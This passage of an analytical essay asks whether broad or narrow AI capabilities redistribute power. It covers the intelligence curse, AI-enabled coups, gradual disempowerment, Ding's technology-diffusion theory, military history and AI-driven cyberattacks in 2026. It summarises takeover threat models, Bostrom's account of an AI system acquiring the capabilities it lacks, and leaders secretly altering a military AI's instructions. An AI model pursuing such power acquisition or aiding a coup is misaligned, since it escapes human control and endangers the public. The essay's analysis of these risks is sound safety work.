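If all four are true, a broad enough capability could change who has power even if nobody used it to attack anyone. That would support premise 4, that influence follows from economic breadth.

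Governments and companies now benefit from investing in people, who are both workers and customers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful actors whose revenue came from AI would get no such return from education, wages or support for the unemployed, and would therefore stop paying for them.

Suppose a government spends $10 billion on training, which raises workers' lifetime earnings by $50 billion. If it taxes the increase at 30 percent, it collects $15 billion, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue would pay for the training. If AI reduces the increase in earnings to $20 billion, the government collects only $6 billion. The training still raises earnings by twice what it costs, but a ruler who cares only about revenue would cancel it.

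A falling labour share doesn't necessarily weaken a government's incentive to train people. The government's return depends on how much training adds to wages, and that amount can still rise under partial automation, so a selfish ruler might spend more on training for a time. The argument that AI weakens this incentive is much stronger if AI can do nearly every task, because there may then be little work worth training people for.

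Firms would still need customers, but this would give them only a weak reason to keep people prosperous. Each firm would prefer that other firms paid the wages its customers spend, and firms that sell to rich owners or governments can manage without a large middle class. Drago and Laine expect power to depend on non-human factors such as land, capital and control over AI. If a few companies supplied most of that AI, they could also threaten to withdraw it from governments that needed it.

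People's political power depends as much on being able to refuse as on being needed. Plantation owners in the American South depended heavily on the labour of enslaved people, who had almost no political power because owners and the state used violence to make them work. People restrain a ruler through their ability to withhold something the ruler needs, and laws that allow strikes or protect people who disobey illegal orders can strengthen that ability. Replacing workers matters most where they are able to refuse.

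*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to the use of force. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants to follow orders. Suppose a plot to seize power needs 20 commanders, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of cooperating. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to 33 percent, and if it replaces all 20, no commander is left to refuse. These figures are only illustrative, because real commanders influence one another, but they show why the last few people able to refuse matter so much.

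Davidson and his co-authors worry most about AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They think a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects. A coup would not require AI to replace teachers, cooks or most office workers. The risk depends more on how many coercive and administrative roles AI can fill than on how much of the economy it covers, so a system with a moderate effect on GDP could have a very large effect on politics.

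*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could gradually displace people from the economy, culture and government without a plot or a single dramatic advance, and that losses in one area could speed up losses in another. For example, a company that replaces its staff with AI may earn more and spend some of the profit lobbying against limits on automation. A government that gets more of its tax revenue from such companies then has more reason to listen to them. Each decision could be reasonable for whoever made it, although most people would object to the combined result.

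*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one. It points out that gradual accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose influence. This assumption is a weakness, because a slow process gives people years to notice the change and elections in which to respond. But the criticism doesn't refute the argument, since voters may disagree about the cause, and countries that slow down may fear losing to those that don't.

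### Evidence from resource-rich states

Drago and Laine base their comparison on states that rely on income from oil or other natural resources. These governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much, and they say many do worse than economically diverse countries at improving ordinary people's living standards. The comparison is useful because these governments' income depends little on their people's work, but these states' record is mixed.

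Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. It puts much of the revenue into a national fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year. Botswana found diamonds a year after independence in 1966, when it was one of the poorest countries in the world. It has held regular elections ever since, and in 2024 voters replaced the party that had governed since independence. Political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for resource income to make them less democratic. Other researchers still think oil helps authoritarian rulers stay in power.

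The Persian Gulf monarchies raise a different problem for the argument. Kuwait and Qatar don't depend on taxing their citizens, but they provide them with free schooling, health care and many government jobs. Rulers can evidently have other reasons to look after people, such as buying loyalty or gaining prestige. These citizens still can't vote their rulers out, so material comfort is poor evidence of political power. Foreign workers do most of the work in both countries but have far fewer rights than citizens. Being needed has not brought them much influence, which again suggests that the ability to refuse matters more.

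None of these countries is a full test of the argument, because they all still need people. Norway taxes its workers heavily, and Gulf rulers rely on soldiers, engineers and officials. The successful cases show that good institutions can survive a large income from sources other than work, but they provide little evidence about whether institutions would survive if AI could also do the work of the police and the civil service. Norway's history suggests that institutions matter most if they are in place before the money arrives, which is encouraging for countries that are already democracies.

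### Ownership, votes and law

Retired people show that a group can keep considerable political influence without being economically useful. Most do no paid work, but democracies spend enormous sums on them because they vote, own property and have legal rights to their pensions. However, they have allies that a population without work might lack, because workers expect to grow old and have parents to support.

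Widespread ownership could help in the same way. If citizens owned shares in AI companies and data centres, directly or through a fund like Norway's, they would have an income that didn't depend on wages. But a share is valuable only if courts recognise it and officials enforce the courts' decisions. Votes also depend on people to enforce them. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to help them stay.

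The reply that appeals to ownership and voting is therefore strongest if someone can still refuse unlawful orders. This doesn't require the whole economy to depend on people. A country could automate its farms and offices but still require human approval for arrests, military force and the counting of votes. Davidson and his co-authors also want developers to prevent AI systems from assisting with coups, and want several independent groups to have access to the most powerful systems so that no single group controls them. A military AI that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a conscript who might obey out of fear. But a leader might secretly change the AI's instructions, so outsiders would need a way to check them.

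Institutions can also adapt, sometimes quickly. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text from its papers for 2026. A year later, *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) replaced the ban with a rule that authors may use such text if they disclose it and take full responsibility for their papers. STOC's committee also rewrote its rules before its reviewers had to deal with the 2027 submissions.

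In both cases, the people who wanted new rules had the authority to adopt them. A conference committee can demand a video because researchers still want its approval. Workers who have lost their bargaining power, or officials whose jobs AI has taken over, may find it much harder to get the rules they need. It would be safer to decide now, while governments and companies still depend on people, which powers people must keep.

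## Power between states and narrow capabilities that cause harm

A government that limits its own use of AI, for example by requiring a person to approve every arrest, may worry that a rival country won't. How much power it would lose by keeping those limits depends on how technology makes countries powerful. If most of the gains go to the country that invents something first, a delay of a few months could mean a large loss of power. If they go to the countries that use inventions most widely, a government could keep people in charge of its police and courts and still gain more power than its rival.

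### Inventing first or spreading widely

Many political scientists have argued that a country rises by dominating a few new industries while they are growing fast. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of this view, that a great power becomes dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding argues instead that a country overtakes its rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than they do, even if somebody else invented it. This is premise 4 applied to states, because a country's power depends on how much of its economy uses the technology.

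Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, discuss the book's three historical cases with Ding.

| Industrial revolution | Leading industries | What spread widely, according to Ding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Textiles and steam engines | Machinery and factories in Britain | Britain took the lead |
| Second | Electricity and chemicals, with Germany strong in chemicals | Machine tools and interchangeable parts in the United States | The United States overtook Britain |
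| Third | Consumer electronics, led by Japan | Computers in the United States | The United States kept its lead |

The British case does little to distinguish the two accounts, because Britain was also strong in the new industries. The German and Japanese cases are more informative. German chemists made celebrated breakthroughs, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. Japan dominated several new industries in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, although the traditional account implies that it should have.

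Ding attributes these differences largely to engineering skills. A country needs a few brilliant inventors to create a technology, but many ordinary engineers to adapt it to breweries, railways and banks. British workers learned mechanics at evening lectures during the first industrial revolution, and American universities taught computer science to large numbers of students during the third. For a larger group of countries, Ding also compares software engineering training with the spread of computers. This comparison can't easily show which came first, since a country that uses many computers has good reason to train more engineers.

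Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that a theory in which the benefits take decades is of little use to politicians. Ding replies that researchers can look for early signs in patents, but patent data was misleading even for electricity. Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics". Ding accepts that this needs more work, and suggests that the small group that benefits a lot from support for a leading industry has more reason to lobby than the many people who each benefit a little from wide diffusion. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that the book should specify which kinds of training work before looking at which countries succeeded. They also want more attention to countries' dependence on foreign suppliers, who may be able to cut them off.

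David Kang, another reviewer, thinks that Japan's culture and politics, including its unwillingness to reform its economy, held it back even more than its smaller population did. China has four times America's population, so it could match America's GDP with a quarter of its output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and he prefers a measure that multiplies GDP by GDP per person. China's GDP is about 65 percent of America's at market exchange rates, and its GDP per person is about 16 percent of America's, so China scores 0.10 when the United States is set at 1. Japan in the early 1990s had about half of America's population and 71 percent of its GDP, so it scored about 1.0.

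Adjusting for the cost of living changes these scores a great deal and weakens their apparent support for Ding. Ding also puts Japan's peak GDP per person at 85 percent of America's, a figure that presumably allows for Japan's high prices and gives a score of about 0.36. With the same adjustment, China's GDP is already about 30 percent larger than America's, which gives a score of about 0.42. By that measure, China is at least as serious a challenger as Japan was.

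### AI in the United States and China

Ding argued in an interview with The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. In his book, he acknowledges China's growing research spending, scientific publications and patents, but points to its weaker software engineering education and its businesses' lower adoption of digital technology. He therefore thinks American leaders worry too much about inventions leaking to China. He considers it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students, many of whom would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

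Ding's forecast predates most of the growth in business use of AI. Most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, so the United States is still at an early stage of adoption. In China, State Grid's patents suggest that one very large company is adapting AI to its own work. Cheap Chinese open-weight models could speed up adoption in China, but American firms can run them too. Rankings of the two countries' best models measure invention, so they aren't a test of Ding's theory. A fair test would be to ask firms in both countries the same questions about which tasks they do with AI and how often.

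### Electricity and armed forces

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply similar reasoning to war. They expect a general-purpose technology to strengthen an army or navy through many separate uses and to raise the output of the factories that supply it. They also expect the largest effects to take decades.

Electricity is the main case. French forces used searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris in 1870 and 1871. By 1914, about half of Britain's battle fleet had electrical systems that let one director aim and fire a ship's guns together. Radio helped admirals coordinate ships they couldn't see. Many people had expected more dramatic uses, such as electric rays that could destroy armies. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

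Factories may have mattered more than any of these devices. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe attribute much of such increases to cheap electricity. Electric motors surely helped, but so did enormous government orders, and we can't separate the two effects by studying one war.

The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. The submarine, a narrow technology, fitted more easily into existing navies. The US Navy introduced what historians generally consider the first modern submarine in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them by 1913. The comparison is imperfect, since submarines relied on electric motors and batteries underwater.

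Ding and Dafoe also argue that armed forces benefit most from a general-purpose technology if they can draw on a strong civilian industry. In 1904 Russia became the first country to jam enemy radio in combat, but it had too little electrical industry to exploit the technology fully. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Other scholars expect commercial technologies like AI to spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armies. Open-weight models give that view some support, since almost any army can download one. But an army also needs engineers, secure computers and suitable data, which are harder to acquire.

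### Capabilities that decide a contest

Codebreaking is a narrow skill that has had large effects. Ding and Dafoe cite an assessment that radio intelligence, which included reading German messages, was the most important single factor in defeating Germany's submarines in the First World War. British codebreakers also read a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. Its publication in 1917 helped bring the United States into the war, although German attacks on American ships were another major cause.

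Nuclear weapons had a still larger effect. Japan surrendered within days of the atomic bombings of August 1945. Historians dispute how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week. But few doubt that nuclear weapons have since made their owners much more dangerous to invade.

Codebreaking and nuclear weapons were so influential because each affected something on which a great deal depended, such as whether ships could avoid submarines or whether a city could survive an attack, and because the other side had no quick counter. Defenders countered poison gas quickly. German troops broke open part of the Allied line with it in April 1915, but Allied soldiers had improvised masks within days and better ones within months. Codebreakers can lose their advantage almost as fast. When the German navy changed the Enigma cipher machines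 on its Atlantic submarines in February 1942, British codebreakers lost access to most of those messages until December.

The United States drew on a broad economy to build the first atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and relied on some of America's largest chemical and engineering companies, but it cost only about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of US war spending. Later nuclear powers needed much less industry. North Korea, a poor country, tested its first bomb in 2006. Ding and Dafoe themselves note that a country can maintain strong nuclear forces without a strong civilian nuclear industry.

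Premise 4 is therefore wrong as a general rule about military power. It is more accurate for long wars, in which factories have to replace ships, aircraft and ammunition for years, and for kinds of influence other than deterrence. North Korea's bomb helps protect its government from invasion, but it hasn't given the country much say over trade rules or technical standards.

### Exchanging one capability for others

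A narrow capability could also bring broad influence if its owner can use it to acquire other capabilities. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that could make an AI system extremely powerful: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, persuasion, hacking, technological research and producing wealth. He discusses how a system with only one of them might be able to obtain the rest. For example, a system that excelled at making money could pay people to do what it couldn't do itself, and one that excelled at AI research could give itself the missing skills.

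Some capabilities are much easier to exchange than others. Money buys almost anything that is for sale, whereas playing perfect chess earns some prizes at most. Nuclear weapons are surprisingly hard to exchange. Only the United States had them between 1945 and 1949, but it could not use them to make the Soviet Union give up control of Eastern Europe.

Each exchange also takes time, during which other people can respond. A bank can freeze stolen money, and a government can seize computers. Bostrom's idea is most worrying for AI research, because a developer could make the exchange inside its own data centres without anyone else's cooperation. But the developer would still need enough chips for its experiments, and in 2026 there was only weak evidence that AI research was already sustaining its own acceleration.

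### Why damage can come before wealth

Weak links limit production, but an attacker may need to break only one of them. Jones gives the example of an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering, which might enrich the economy only slowly but which a criminal could soon use to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The harm would be greatest if the target supplied something like electricity, whose loss costs the economy far more than its share of GDP.

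Suppose an organisation has 100 computer systems, and each has a 1 percent chance of containing a weakness that an intruder could use. An intruder with time to examine five systems has about a 5 percent chance of finding a weakness. If AI lets the intruder examine all 100, the chance rises to 63 percent, even though the AI is no better than a person at examining any one of them. Defenders have to protect all 100, and if they reduce the chance of a weakness in each system to 0.1 percent, the intruder's chance falls to about 10 percent.

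The asymmetry has limits. Many organisations keep backups, so breaking one system doesn't always stop production. An attack may also require several steps, and an attacker who is bad at one of them can fail completely.

The danger from a harmful capability also depends on how many people hold it. Jones observes that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare. Suppose one person in a million would be willing to cause a massacre, and that willingness is unrelated to access to weapons. If 1,000 people each had a weapon that could cause a massacre, there would be about a 0.1 percent chance that any of them was willing to use it that way. If 100 million people had one, about 100 of them would be willing. A weapon can therefore become far more dangerous as more people get it, even if it has no other use.

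### What AI has changed in cyberattacks

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. The model is a general one, so its hacking record is evidence about one narrow capability within a broad system.

An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considers the two skills separately. To assess exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure that skill. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

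Mythos Preview's advantage in finding weaknesses is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to the organisations in its programme, so much of the increase could have come from more searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, but curl is widely used and heavily checked software, and its maintainers had already used other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

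If so, one weak skill had limited attackers too. Earlier models could find many weaknesses but could rarely use them to take full control of a program, whereas Mythos Preview often could. An improvement in that skill could therefore raise the danger by more than the test scores suggest. People were also still necessary. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that the effects might depend on how well people could direct these models and check their results.

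By autumn the effects were visible outside tests. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining ready-made software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They searched for weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than people working without such tools, and at low cost. But the weaknesses they used were not new, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is more like an intruder examining 100 systems instead of five than a new kind of weapon.

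The NCSC's evidence is about attacks, and damage may have risen less, especially since these attacks were easy to detect. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Both reports could be right if most attackers were still using old flaws.

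On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though nobody had planted a flaw in it. If attackers get models that can do this, the age of the weaknesses will be less reassuring.

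### The same skill in defenders' hands

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said AI was finding weaknesses in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. The security company Palo Alto Networks claimed that leading models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The developers of Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026.

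After finding a flaw, defenders still have to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything, and get every user to install it. A large software company may release a fix in a day, while a hospital may take months to install it because it can't easily switch off its equipment. Publishing a fix can also alert attackers to the flaw, so finding flaws faster may briefly increase the danger for users who update slowly.

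The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders can't use AI the same way attackers do. An obvious reason is that an attacker who fails can try again, whereas a defensive system that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network does harm itself. David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on.

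The balance could later favour defenders, who can examine their own software before releasing it and protect millions of users with one correction. An attacker who uses an unknown weakness also risks revealing it, which would let the victim and everyone else fix it. For states, cyberattack is more like codebreaking than nuclear weapons, because a successful attack can destroy the advantage that made it possible. How quickly the attacker loses that advantage depends on how fast hospitals, power companies and small firms make repairs. Those repairs require many competent engineers, the resource that Ding considers decisive in the long competition between great powers.
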